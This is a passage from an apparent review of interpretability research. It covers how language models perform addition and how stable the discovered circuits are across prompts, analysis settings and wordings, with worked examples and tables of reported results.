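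Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition most closely in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move information about the two numbers to the "=" position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the representation of the total, and later blocks convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the middle blocks combine the two numbers. They suspect that the blocks use something like the identity cos(a+b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), though the model may use other methods alongside it.

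A later study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that appear to do the combining. Their activity repeats with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent on sums of numbers between 1 and 100. Removing all the other MLP neurons in the layer instead left accuracy at 86 per cent. The remaining errors came mostly from sums of two large numbers, so the researchers think they may have missed some neurons with long periods.

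The same neurons help with calendar questions. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. This makes the mechanism look general, but Feucht and colleagues had to magnify the circles tenfold to steer the model's answers reliably. They also warn against assuming that the mechanism exists in other models.

### Where the accounts disagree

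All four accounts predict that a capable model will answer 95, so the answer can't distinguish between them. They differ on which units should be active and what should happen on other sums.

| Account | What should be active on 36+59 | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Units specific to this pair of numbers | The units that matter here also matter on many unrelated sums |
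| Bag of heuristics | Neurons for many simple rules, each giving 95 a little support | Removing one rule's neurons does equal harm to sums that don't fit the rule |
| Digit groups | One group for the units digit, another for the tens, and something else for the carry | Swapping the units group regularly changes the other digits |
| Circles | Neurons that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 | Important units follow no repeating pattern |

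The existing evidence counts against the idea that the model memorises whole sums. Removing 28 neurons spoils most of the grid, which would be hard to explain if the model stored each sum separately. But according to Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, and uses entries such as 6+9 inside larger sums. If 36+59 were the only prompt tested, a unit that stored the entry for 6+9 would look the same as one that stored the entire sum.

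The same neuron can fit all three of the other accounts. For example, a neuron that is active when the total is divisible by 5 follows a simple rule, could help produce the units digit, and has a period of 5. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some heuristics may be fragments of their digit groups. In a small exploratory check, they found a neuron for even totals in the units group and one for totals from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. Ameisen and colleagues also see similarities between their features and the circles, but found important features for numbers beginning with 9 or 95, which don't fit a repeating pattern. The accounts may well be partial descriptions of one system.

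They may also each be right about different models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that several strategies work when each answer is a single token. The kind of representation a model learned depended partly on chance and on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

A few chosen sums can still distinguish between the accounts within one model. For example, 36+39=75, 36+49=85 and 36+59=95 all have the same first number, add 6 to 9 in the units and carry 1. A neuron that depends only on the units digits should respond equally to all three. A neuron with a period of 20 should respond equally to 75 and 95, which both leave a remainder of 15 when divided by 20, but differently to 85, which leaves 5, half a period away. Such a neuron mixes information from the units and tens, so it would not belong in a strictly separate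 digit group. Feucht and colleagues found neurons with a period of 20 in Llama 3.1 8B, but Baeumel and colleagues worked mainly on the earlier Llama 3 8B, so a direct comparison would need both analyses on one model.

Swapping activations between prompts can test whether the units group supplies the carry as well as its digit. The researcher runs the model on 36+21=57 and inserts the units group's activations from 36+59=95. An answer of 55 would mean that the group supplied only its digit, as Baeumel and colleagues would expect. An answer of 65 would mean that it also supplied the carry, and 95 would mean that it supplied the whole total. Starting from 36+51=87 would not distinguish the last two cases, because both would give 95.

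### What one prompt can establish

The most straightforward claims that need only one prompt are claims that something can happen. If Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the rough size and the last digit of 36+59 along separate paths, then it can do so, however it handles other sums. The evidence for the paths has to be good, but more prompts would only show how common they are.

One prompt can also refute a universal claim. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had worked out 36+59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their graph for the same question showed the parallel paths instead. If the graph is right, this case disproves the claim that models always describe their own arithmetic accurately, but it does not show how often they get it wrong. Similarly, if a model still answers 36+59 correctly after a researcher ablates a particular head,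 this disproves the claim that every sum requires that head.

A single prompt is also a good source of hypotheses. The idea that a model has a feature for 6 plus 9 is specific enough to test on 16+29, 41+54 and the rest of the grid, and few people would have thought to look for it in journal citations. But the prompt that led to the idea can't also count as a test of it, because the researcher chose the hypothesis to fit that prompt.

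Sometimes the question is about a single event. Suppose an accounting assistant puts 85 on an invoice instead of 95, and the company wants to know why. Other sums are useful for comparison, but the company doesn't need a general account of how the model adds. Courts likewise decide what caused a particular accident without first establishing how often such accidents occur. A researcher with the original prompt, settings and model weights is better placed than a court because she can rerun the event with one activation changed, though her explanation will still depend on the counterfactual prompt she chose.

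A more ambitious defence of studying a single prompt is that understanding a mechanism can justify conclusions about untested inputs. Someone who sees how a mechanical calculator carries a 1 doesn't have to try every sum to trust it. Close study of one prompt may also reveal steps that an average would blur. If a model used one method for sums with a carry and another for sums without, a circuit averaged over both might not describe either method.

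*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) applies this reasoning to addition in Llama 3.1 8B. It argues that finding a general, reliable circuit supports trust in the model's answers to sums it has not seen, as long as the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit keeps controlling the answer. The original prompt can't show that this condition holds for other prompts. The evidence that this circuit is general also came from thousands of sums and several tasks.

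Other sciences have the same difficulty. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* gives the example of a welfare-to-work programme that does well in a pilot study but may fail in another population if the two populations differ in ways that affect how the programme works. The sum 36+59 involves a carry, adds two two-digit numbers and totals less than 100, and any of these properties could matter in the same way. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found an abrupt change at 100 in the main direction of variation between number representations, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. A model might therefore use different mechanisms for 36+59 and 136+259, and finding out would require running at least one more prompt.

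## How much does a circuit change from one prompt to the next in the same task?

A connection between two parts of a model can matter much more on one prompt than on another in the same task. Méloux and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small on two tasks, greater-than and indirect object identification (IOI). They computed each connection's effect exactly on every prompt and found that its standard deviation across prompts was often close to half its mean, a coefficient of variation of about 0.5.

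Suppose the same were true of addition, and that a connection's effect on the correct answer's lead averaged 1.5 over all two-digit sums, with a standard deviation of 0.75. If the effects followed a bell curve, the effect would be below 0.75 for about one sum in six and above 2.25 for another one in six. A researcher who happened to choose one of those sums as the only prompt would misjudge the average by at least half.

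Gradient estimates vary even more relative to their means than exact effects do. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the two were equal, about one prompt in six would give a score with the opposite sign to the average. The EAP scores had a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects, but their means were reduced by a larger proportion. A connection that hardly matters can also have a high ratio of standard deviation to mean, because dividing by a mean near zero makes any spread look large.

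### Repeating the search on new prompts

Averaging the scores over many prompts removes much of this variation. To measure how much remains, Méloux and colleagues changed the dataset and repeated the whole search with EAP-IG, the version that averages gradients along a path. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, which is about ten times as large. The circuit error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

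| Change to the dataset | Mean Jaccard index | Coefficient of variation of the index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.335 | 0.440 |
| Fresh dataset from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.132 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.131 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72 per cent of their connections when their Jaccard index is 0.561, and about 88 per cent when it is 0.790. The bottom row isn't fully comparable with the others, because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts. For the five combinations of model and task that appear in all three rows, the mean indices are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

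Redrawing a dataset from itself changed the circuit more than replacing it did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the bootstrap has the effect of a small sample, while the general mechanism stays the same under broader changes to the prompts. But in standard statistical theory, averages over redrawn datasets vary about as much as averages over fresh datasets of the same size. The original and fresh datasets may have differed. On IOI, the two Llama models' circuits had errors of 0.66 and 0.69 with redrawn data, but 0.15 and 0.22 with fresh data. A separate test of analysis settings, which involved no redrawing, gave errors of 0.65 and 0.69. The original prompts therefore seem to explain the high errors, and they may also explain some of the low overlap.

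The larger models had less stable circuits on IOI. The mean index under the bootstrap was 0.67 for GPT-2 small but 0.39 and 0.34 for the two Llama models. Size may explain this, but the models also come from different families. On subject-verb agreement, the Llama models scored 0.66 and 0.69. GPT-2 small scored 1.00, the maximum, but its circuits on that task had only one connection under the standard settings.

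Many of the other circuits were also tiny, because the search stopped as soon as the chosen connections formed a path from input to output. With standard settings, the Llama circuits for IOI had seven connections. Replacing one of the seven lowers the Jaccard index to 6/8, or 0.75, and replacing two lowers it to 5/9, or 0.56. These circuits also disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of the prompts, so few researchers would accept them as explanations. The GPT-2 small circuits for IOI are stronger evidence, because their error was only 0.11 and their mean index of 0.67 was still below 0.8, the minimum that the paper tentatively proposes for calling a circuit stable.

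Better scoring can remove some of the instability. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) replaced the EAP-IG score with one based on conductance. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the path between the two inputs, while conductance multiplies the change at each step of the path by the gradient at that step and sums the results.

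Suppose an activation rises by 1 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 2, and by 3 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. It has changed the output by 1 × 2 + 3 × 0 = 2, and conductance gives it that score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the activation, 4, by the average gradient, 1, and gives it a score of 4.

Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task, searched for a circuit using each set, and compared the circuits in all six pairs. They did this for three language tasks and four models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. Circuits found with conductance overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more, with similar faithfulness. They analysed each wording separately after finding that the circuit differs between wordings. Their method reduces errors in the estimates, but it can't remove the variation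 between prompts that also appears with exact patching.

### Analysing the same prompts differently

A circuit can change even if the prompts stay the same. Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of settings on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. For the greater-than task, summing the scores over prompts and replacing activations with averages gave a circuit of 28 connections. Taking the median score and using activations from counterfactual prompts gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet their errors were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.20.

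The difference in size between the circuits explains part of this result. Even if the larger circuit had contained all 10 connections of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36. On IOI, two circuits with six and nine connections shared only one connection.

The researchers varied several settings at once and collected 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. Of the model's 32,491 possible connections, 464 appeared in at least one circuit. Only four of the connections they list appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits. The most common, which runs from one of the last MLP blocks to the logits, appeared in 91.5 per cent. It looks as if a few connections are stable and the others depend on the settings.

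The circuit also depends on the counterfactual prompts. In another test, Méloux and colleagues made these prompts by adding random noise to the vectors for certain tokens. The circuits changed with the amount of noise, and their overlap varied most at a moderate level. A researcher who reports one circuit for one noise level would miss this variation.

The paper acknowledges several limits. It tests only EAP and its relatives, although it predicts similar problems in any method that averages variable scores and then applies a cut-off. The exact measurements cover one small model and two tasks, and none of the tasks is addition. The Jaccard index gives a vital connection the same weight as a marginal one. Unstable circuits don't prove that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, since some of the variation could be noise that more data or better estimates would remove.

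### A faithfulness score from one prompt

A circuit found on one prompt is hard to judge from that prompt alone. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit on each of many prompts in GPT-2 small. They scored each circuit by its unfaithfulness, the distance between its faithfulness and the ideal of 1, so a perfect circuit scores 0. On one prompt of the form "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]", a circuit with 31 connections scored 0.267. As they enlarged the circuit, its score rose to about 80.

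They argue that such extreme scores come mostly from dividing by a number close to zero. A faithfulness score divides by the full model's effect, which is how far the model's output measure moves between the counterfactual prompt and the original. When that effect is tiny, a small error looks enormous. Suppose a circuit's effect is too large by 0.08 on each of two prompts. If the full model's effect is 0.8 on the first prompt and 0.001 on the second, the unfaithfulness is 0.1 on the first and 80 on the second.

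The data mostly support this explanation. Prompts on which the full model had a small effect tended to have worse unfaithfulness scores but smaller absolute errors. This pattern held for most wordings in two models. However, many correlations were not statistically significant, and the greater-than task was a partial exception. Wu and colleagues also found that when the model responds weakly, the many minor connections outside the circuit account for a larger share of its response.

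They recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing. In the example, the two errors total 0.16 and the full model's effects total 0.801, so the unfaithfulness is 0.20. Averaging the two separate scores would give about 40. A study of one prompt has nothing to add up, but it can report the circuit's effect and the full model's effect separately, so that readers can see whether the divisor is close to zero.

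A small circuit may also match the full model on a single prompt by coincidence, then lose the match as it grows. Wu and colleagues use this to explain why single-prompt scores can get worse as circuits improve. A faithfulness of 0.8 on 36+59 could be such a coincidence, and the researcher would need to test other sums to rule it out.

### Which parts recur from sum to sum

Li and Subramani's separate circuits for 1,000 prompts per task allow a direct comparison between prompts. The six tasks include additions such as "Compute: 47 + 63 =", and the five models have between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters. In the main results, the circuit for a prompt is the tenth of the model's units with the highest scores. The researchers then measured how consistently the same units appeared:

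reuse = units found in at least half of the circuits / units in each circuit

Suppose the circuits for three sums are {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, C, E} and {A, B, F, G}. A, B and C each appear in at least two of the three circuits, so reuse is 3/4, or 75 per cent.

With EAP-IG, the median reuse over all models and tasks was 88.6 per cent when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9 per cent when they were MLP neurons. The circuit sizes in the paper give approximate figures for addition alone:

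| Model | Heads and blocks | Heads only | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | almost none in the circuits | 3.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 96% | almost none in the circuits | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 69% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 86% | 76% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 84% | 78% | 3.8% |

The figures for the two Gemma models are weaker evidence of consistency than they look. Each circuit has 24 members, nearly all of them MLP blocks, and these models have only 26 blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22. The heads in the other models are better evidence. In Llama 3.2 3B, a circuit for one sum contains all 28 blocks and about 42 of the 672 heads, and 29 heads appear in at least half of the circuits. If the heads were chosen at random, almost certainly none would appear that often.

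High reuse doesn't show that a model has a settled method for the task. Li and Subramani also studied OLMo 2 1B, whose developers released copies saved during training. Counting only heads and blocks that appeared in at least 95 per cent of the circuits, they found that reuse was highest very early in training, when the model could hardly add.

The low figures for neurons may overstate how much the circuit changes between sums. They exclude even a neuron that appears in 49 per cent of the circuits, so two sums may share far more than 4 per cent of their neurons. A neuron for totals ending in 5 would apply to only one sum in ten, so it would fall below the threshold even if it did the same job each time. Some of the differences between circuits may also come from the counterfactuals, because each sum was paired with another chosen at random.

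Stronger neurons recur more often. Reuse for addition rises to 10 to 17 per cent when the circuits contain only the top 1 per cent of neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani also tried features from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations using few active units at a time. Reuse for addition was 41 per cent with features and 4 per cent with neurons. The features in Anthropic's graph of 36+59 come from a different kind of network, so the 41 per cent figure may not apply to them.

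The few neurons that recur can be very important. About 850 appear in at least half of Gemma 2 2B's addition circuits, which is less than 0.4 per cent of all its MLP neurons. Zeroing them reduced the model's accuracy on addition to 0 per cent. On IOI, by contrast, removing the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100 per cent, while removing the features in each prompt's own circuit made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the wording of the prompt, and that the features that pick out the name vary from prompt to prompt.

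### Parts that recur in other tasks too

Heads and blocks that recur across addition prompts mostly recur in other tasks too. Li and Subramani removed each task's recurring circuit and compared the loss of accuracy on that task with the average loss from removing the other five tasks' circuits. For heads and blocks, the difference averaged only 0.7 percentage points. Removing the circuit for science questions, for example, could damage another task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar differences of 1.6 points for heads and blocks and 36.1 for neurons.

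This is probably because tasks share most of their heads and blocks. In the Gemma models, the circuit for evaluating logical expressions was identical to the one for IOI. Neuron circuits for different tasks had a Jaccard index of at most 0.19, except for two closely related sets of science questions.

Three heads in Llama 3.2 3B were in the circuits for all six tasks. One of them put 76 per cent of its attention from the last token on the marker at the beginning of the text, a common pattern in heads that are contributing little. Another attended mostly to the body of the prompt, with 34 per cent of its attention on the digits in addition prompts. Attending to digits is useful for adding, but the same head put 47 per cent of its attention on the names in IOI prompts.

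Addition has some heads and blocks of its own. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing those that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit reduced accuracy by about 83 percentage points on addition and about 18 points on other tasks. But researchers need prompts from other tasks to tell these parts from the shared ones.

These results may depend on how the researchers scored the units. They repeated the work with relevance patching, which changes how gradients pass back through the model. The circuits of heads and blocks from the two methods often had little in common, with a Jaccard index between 0.15 and 0.45 even in the Llama models, where the two sets of scores agreed best. Relevance patching gave lower reuse of heads and blocks for addition, between about 56 and 88 per cent, while reuse of neurons stayed between 3 and 5 per cent. None of the five models has more than 4 billion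 parameters, and Li and Subramani note that larger ones might behave differently.

### The odds for a part found on one sum

In Llama 3.2 3B, 29 heads each appear in at least half of the addition circuits. The average circuit has 42 heads, so between 14.5 and 29 of them must come from this group. A head picked at random from the circuit for a random sum therefore has a 35 to 69 per cent chance of being one that appears in at least half of the circuits.

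The same calculation gives between 2 and 4 per cent for a neuron. Choosing only from the strongest 1 per cent of neurons raises this to between 7 and 13 per cent. These odds are for circuits that EAP-IG found on two-digit sums in a single wording.

A researcher who studies only 36+59 therefore has reason to expect the MLP blocks in the circuit for that prompt, and many of the heads, to matter on 12+33 too. But most of those parts also matter for tasks unrelated to addition, so the researcher learns little from them about how the model adds. An individual neuron could be much more informative, for example if it responds only to totals near 95, but it probably won't be in the circuit for 12+33.

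## Does rewording a problem call up a different circuit?

People ask for sums in full sentences, word problems and code as well as in symbols. If every wording had its own circuit, a study of "36+59=" would be a poor guide to the other wordings.

An early study, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani et al., 2024), changed the prompts for GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. That circuit seems to find the name that occurs twice, suppress it and output the other one. The procedure should fail when both names occur twice, but the model could still do the task. The study found that the model reused all of the circuit's components and only added some input connections. Later studies have compared many more wordings, and most have found larger differences.

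### Circuits that group by template

Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for the same task, written in various templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. For subject-verb agreement, they used 15 sentence structures, each in a singular and a plural version. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost no connections in common across groups. Circuits also differed between templates on indirect object identification (IOI) and the greater-than task, and in Pythia-160M, an open model of similar size.

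They describe one pair of agreement prompts in detail. The first, "The senators like to watch television shows and", calls for a plural verb. The second, "The teachers the parent", calls for a singular one, as in "The teachers the parent likes". The two circuits have 712 and 754 connections and a Jaccard index of 0.126, so they share 164 connections. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 17.

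Wu and colleagues then tried the first prompt's circuit on the second prompt. The full model gave the correct verb forms 0.12 more probability than the wrong ones, and the second prompt's own circuit gave them 0.07 more. With the first prompt's circuit, the wrong forms got 0.22 more probability than the correct ones. The researchers conclude that this circuit pushed the model in the wrong direction. However, they do not report the difference when every activation comes from the counterfactual, "The teachers the parents". That prompt calls for the other verb form, so the wrong forms probably got more probability there too, and the first prompt's circuit may have had little effect.

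The templates also differ in which noun the counterfactual changes. In ten of the 15 structures, it switches the first noun between singular and plural, and in the other five it switches the second. Because patching identifies the parts of the model that respond to the change, the two changes could produce different circuits even if the model processed all the sentences in much the same way. Wu and colleagues do not separate this effect from the effect of wording.

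Wu and colleagues also tested whether the problem occurs in sparse models. They used small coding models that other researchers had trained with most weights set to zero, which makes the circuit for a task smaller. A smaller circuit might mean that the model had merged its methods for different templates. They compared templates on two Python tasks, choosing the right closing quotation mark and predicting what follows "else" or "elif". Each circuit contained about 5.2 per cent of the model's connections.

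| Task | Ordinary model | Sparse model with similar performance |
|---|---|---|
| Closing quotation mark | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| "else" or "elif" | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The figures are average Jaccard indices for circuits from different templates. Circuits in the sparse model, which has 3.7 million non-zero weights out of 110 million, overlapped no more than those in the ordinary model. Among the sparse models, those with fewer non-zero weights had more overlap between templates. But overlap between the two tasks also rose, by about as much as overlap between templates did for quotation marks. The sparsest models may reuse their parts more whatever the task.

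Two random circuits of this size would have an index of about 0.03, so circuits with an index of 0.3 or 0.4 are far from completely separate. The near-zero overlap between GPT-2 small's agreement circuits seems to be an extreme case.

Wu and colleagues conclude that because people can word a task in countless ways, it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for it, or to predict what changing a known circuit will do on an unfamiliar wording. They suggest using circuit overlap between templates as a rough guide to how far to trust such a change. This is sensible, but low overlap does not prove that a circuit will fail on another template.

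### The same head with different inputs

A model can also use the same component in different ways for two wordings of a problem. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, using a method that traces a circuit from one run of the model without a counterfactual prompt.

An attention head computes how much to attend to each earlier token by comparing information at that token's position with information at the current one. The method splits this comparison into separate directions and calculates how much each earlier component contributed along each direction. It then removes the largest contributions one at a time until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. Franco and colleagues call the removed contributions signals. They repeat the process for the components that produced the signals,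 working back towards the input.

They applied the method to IOI prompts with two name orders and 15 surface wordings. The answer is the first of the two names in "When Anna and Paul went out, Paul gave a drink to" and the second in "When Paul and Anna went out, Paul gave a drink to". GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clusters, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording. A rewording that leaves the circuit unchanged in one model may therefore change it in another.

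One GPT-2 small head that copies the answer to the output appears in both clusters, but it receives very different signals in each. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark that name with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer is the first name, that signal would point to the wrong person, and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A list of components would include this head for both name orders without showing that its inputs differ.

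A language model wrote these labels, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. Only 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small, and 31 per cent in the larger Gemma 2 2B, had a label that passed their statistical test. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal. That would be a serious gap in a study of addition, where MLP neurons seem to do much of the computation.

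The researchers also translated the IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and ran them through mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Circuits for more closely related languages were more alike, with a correlation of 0.88 between circuit distance and genealogical distance. Four languages give only six pairs, so this correlation is weak evidence.

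### Trying a circuit on another wording

A more direct test is to find a circuit on one wording and see how well it works on another. Rai and colleagues did this with 32 variants of four tasks, using 600 prompts to find each circuit and 200 others to test it. The tasks were IOI, addition, completing repeated sequences, and entity binding, in which the model must recall an item from a list ("The pen is in box K, the cup is in box M. Box K contains the"). Each circuit contained the top 5 per cent of connections.

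They compared variants in pairs that differed in one respect, such as phrasing or the number of items. For each pair, they ran the first variant's circuit on the second variant's test prompts and compared its faithfulness with that of the second variant's own circuit. They counted the transfer as a failure if the first variant's circuit was less faithful by more than sampling noise, which they estimated with the bootstrap. They repeated the test in the other direction. Not every model could do every task, but the three models together gave 136 pairs.

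| Task | Both directions worked | One direction worked | Neither worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs. Of the other 35, 15 transferred in both directions, 16 in one and 4 in neither, which is a more favourable result than for the full set.

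The failures range from trivial to severe. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit found with prompts about the eighth item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts, while the circuit found with prompts about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.27 on them. The eighth-item circuit did transfer to the first-item prompts. Rai and colleagues suggest that in such cases one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap.

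They regard the seven pairs with no transfer as the best evidence for different mechanisms. The most consistent case is IOI with letters in place of names, as in "Person X gave a drink to Person", where transfer failed in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names fell short by 0.27 on letters, and the circuit for letters fell short by 0.13 on names.

Some of the other pairs are much less convincing. In one entity-binding pair in Qwen2.5 7B, the borrowed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 and the variant's own circuit had 1.08. This counted as a failure because the borrowed circuit scored lower, even though it was closer to the full model, whose score is 1 by definition. In another case, the shortfall was 0.059, just above the noise threshold of 0.053.

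The results for name order in GPT-2 small fit those of Franco and colleagues. On prompts where the answer is the second name, the circuit found on first-name prompts had a faithfulness of 0.52, compared with 0.85 for the circuit found on second-name prompts. On prompts where the answer is the first name, the second-name circuit did almost as well as the first-name circuit, with 0.55 compared with 0.59.

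Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Even two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant had an index of only 0.58.

### One faithful circuit with two mechanisms

Researchers usually handle different wordings by putting them all in one dataset and averaging the scores. Rai and colleagues tested what circuit this produces when the prompts use different mechanisms. They mixed two unrelated tasks in equal parts, keeping the total at 600 prompts, and searched for a single circuit in the usual way. The table gives the results for addition and entity binding in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

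| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's own circuit is almost useless for the other task, but the mixed circuit works at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28 per cent appear in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent in neither.

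The effect doesn't require an equal mixture. When IOI prompts made up 30 per cent of a mixture in GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit reached 88 per cent of the faithfulness of a dedicated IOI circuit. The effect also appeared in GPT-2 small when the researchers patched each connection directly. EAP, the simpler gradient method, failed to reproduce it in two of nine task pairs. In one of those pairs, addition with entity binding, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

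The same thing could happen within arithmetic. Suppose a researcher mixes "36+59=" with word problems and finds a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.9 on both. The faithfulness score would be the same whether the model uses one method for all the prompts or the circuit contains two methods side by side.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. For each prompt, they score every connection and keep the smallest set that accounts for 99 per cent of the total score. They then reduce these sets to 20 dimensions, cluster the prompts with a standard algorithm, and find a circuit for each cluster.

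This put prompts from unrelated tasks into entirely separate clusters. It also did well on the seven pairs of variants with no transfer, where all the IOI prompts and 87 to 99 per cent of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant. In four of the seven pairs, the clusters' circuits also clearly worked on different variants, compared with two pairs for random groups.

For the other pairs, including all five addition pairs, the clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups. The researchers also had to set the number of clusters within a task, because the algorithm produced too many on its own. They regard the clusters as hypotheses that still need testing, and say that researchers must work out what the prompts in each cluster have in common.

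### Why paraphrasing looked harmless

Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts changed circuits less than redrawing the dataset did, which seems to contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that templates are decisive. The main reason is probably that Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. According to Wu and colleagues, such datasets usually contain several templates. If an averaged circuit already includes parts for several wordings, it may change little when paraphrases replace the original prompts.

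The tasks also differed. The sharpest division between templates was in subject-verb agreement, the one task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase. Some of the agreement templates also change which noun the counterfactual alters, whereas a paraphrase normally leaves the roles of the words unchanged.

Circuit size may also matter. Many of Méloux and colleagues' circuits were tiny, such as the seven-connection IOI circuits in the Llama models. The agreement circuits described above have more than 700 connections, and Wu and colleagues used 6,000 for IOI in GPT-2 small. If two wordings shared their seven strongest connections but few of the next 700, a search that stopped at seven would find identical circuits, while one that continued to 700 would find very different ones. This is plausible because some connections near the output recur in most circuits.

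The scoring method probably matters less. Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG, and Wu and colleagues used their conductance score. But Rai and colleagues also used EAP-IG and found large differences between variants, and Franco and colleagues found clusters with a method that involves no patching. Settling the question would require measuring single-prompt and averaged circuits on the same prompts at several sizes.

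### Sums in symbols, sentences and code

Simple rewording seems to affect addition circuits less than IOI or entity-binding circuits. Rai and colleagues tested five variants in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: sums of two numbers, sums of three numbers, and three direct questions such as "How much is 20 plus 40?" Each circuit's faithfulness was at least 0.90 on every variant they tried it on. Two of the five pairs count as one-way transfers, but the largest shortfall was about 0.03, which could count as a failure because sampling noise was so low on these prompts.

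The circuits still differed. The one for "10 + 50 =" and the one for a direct question had a Jaccard index of 0.35, so they shared about half their connections. The circuits for the three questions had indices between 0.51 and 0.56, close to the 0.58 for two halves of a single variant. Rephrasing a question therefore had little effect on the circuit beyond the usual variation between samples, while switching from symbols to a question had more. Each circuit has about 50,000 connections, 5 per cent of the model's roughly one million, which leaves room for parts that only some wordings need.

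The five variants include no word problems and no code, and another study suggests that these are where a circuit for symbols stops working. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, looked for the least movement of information between tokens that would still let Llama 3 8B add. They ended up with a model restricted in three stages:

1. In the first 15 of the 32 layers, no token receives information about particular numbers elsewhere in the prompt. The researchers replace each token's activations with an average over prompts that have the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere.
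2. In the next two layers, the last token can read from all the others.
3. In the remaining 15 layers, the last token works alone, apart from access to the marker at the start of the text.

The researchers developed this route on sums of three numbers, where it preserved 99.5 per cent of the full model's correct answers. Very few heads are needed to read the numbers. The researchers could remove 59 of the 64 heads in the two middle layers and still get 95.5 per cent accuracy. Three important heads each attended to a different number.

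Mamidanna and colleagues then tried the route on other wordings of two-number problems. For addition, it preserved 85.4 per cent of correct answers when the problems were written in symbols and all of them when the problems were written as "What is the sum of" questions. It preserved only 0.5 per cent for a word problem about cookies and 0.1 per cent for a short Python program. The full model solved at least 99.8 per cent of the problems in each of the last two formats, so the prompts were not too hard for it.

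*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* seems to support the opposite conclusion. It studied three Llama models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on the same calculations written in symbols, word problems and Python code. For each format, it identified the MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards with the largest effects at the last token, then kept those that appeared in all three lists. About 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's performance on addition and subtraction when the activity of all the other late neurons was replaced with averages.

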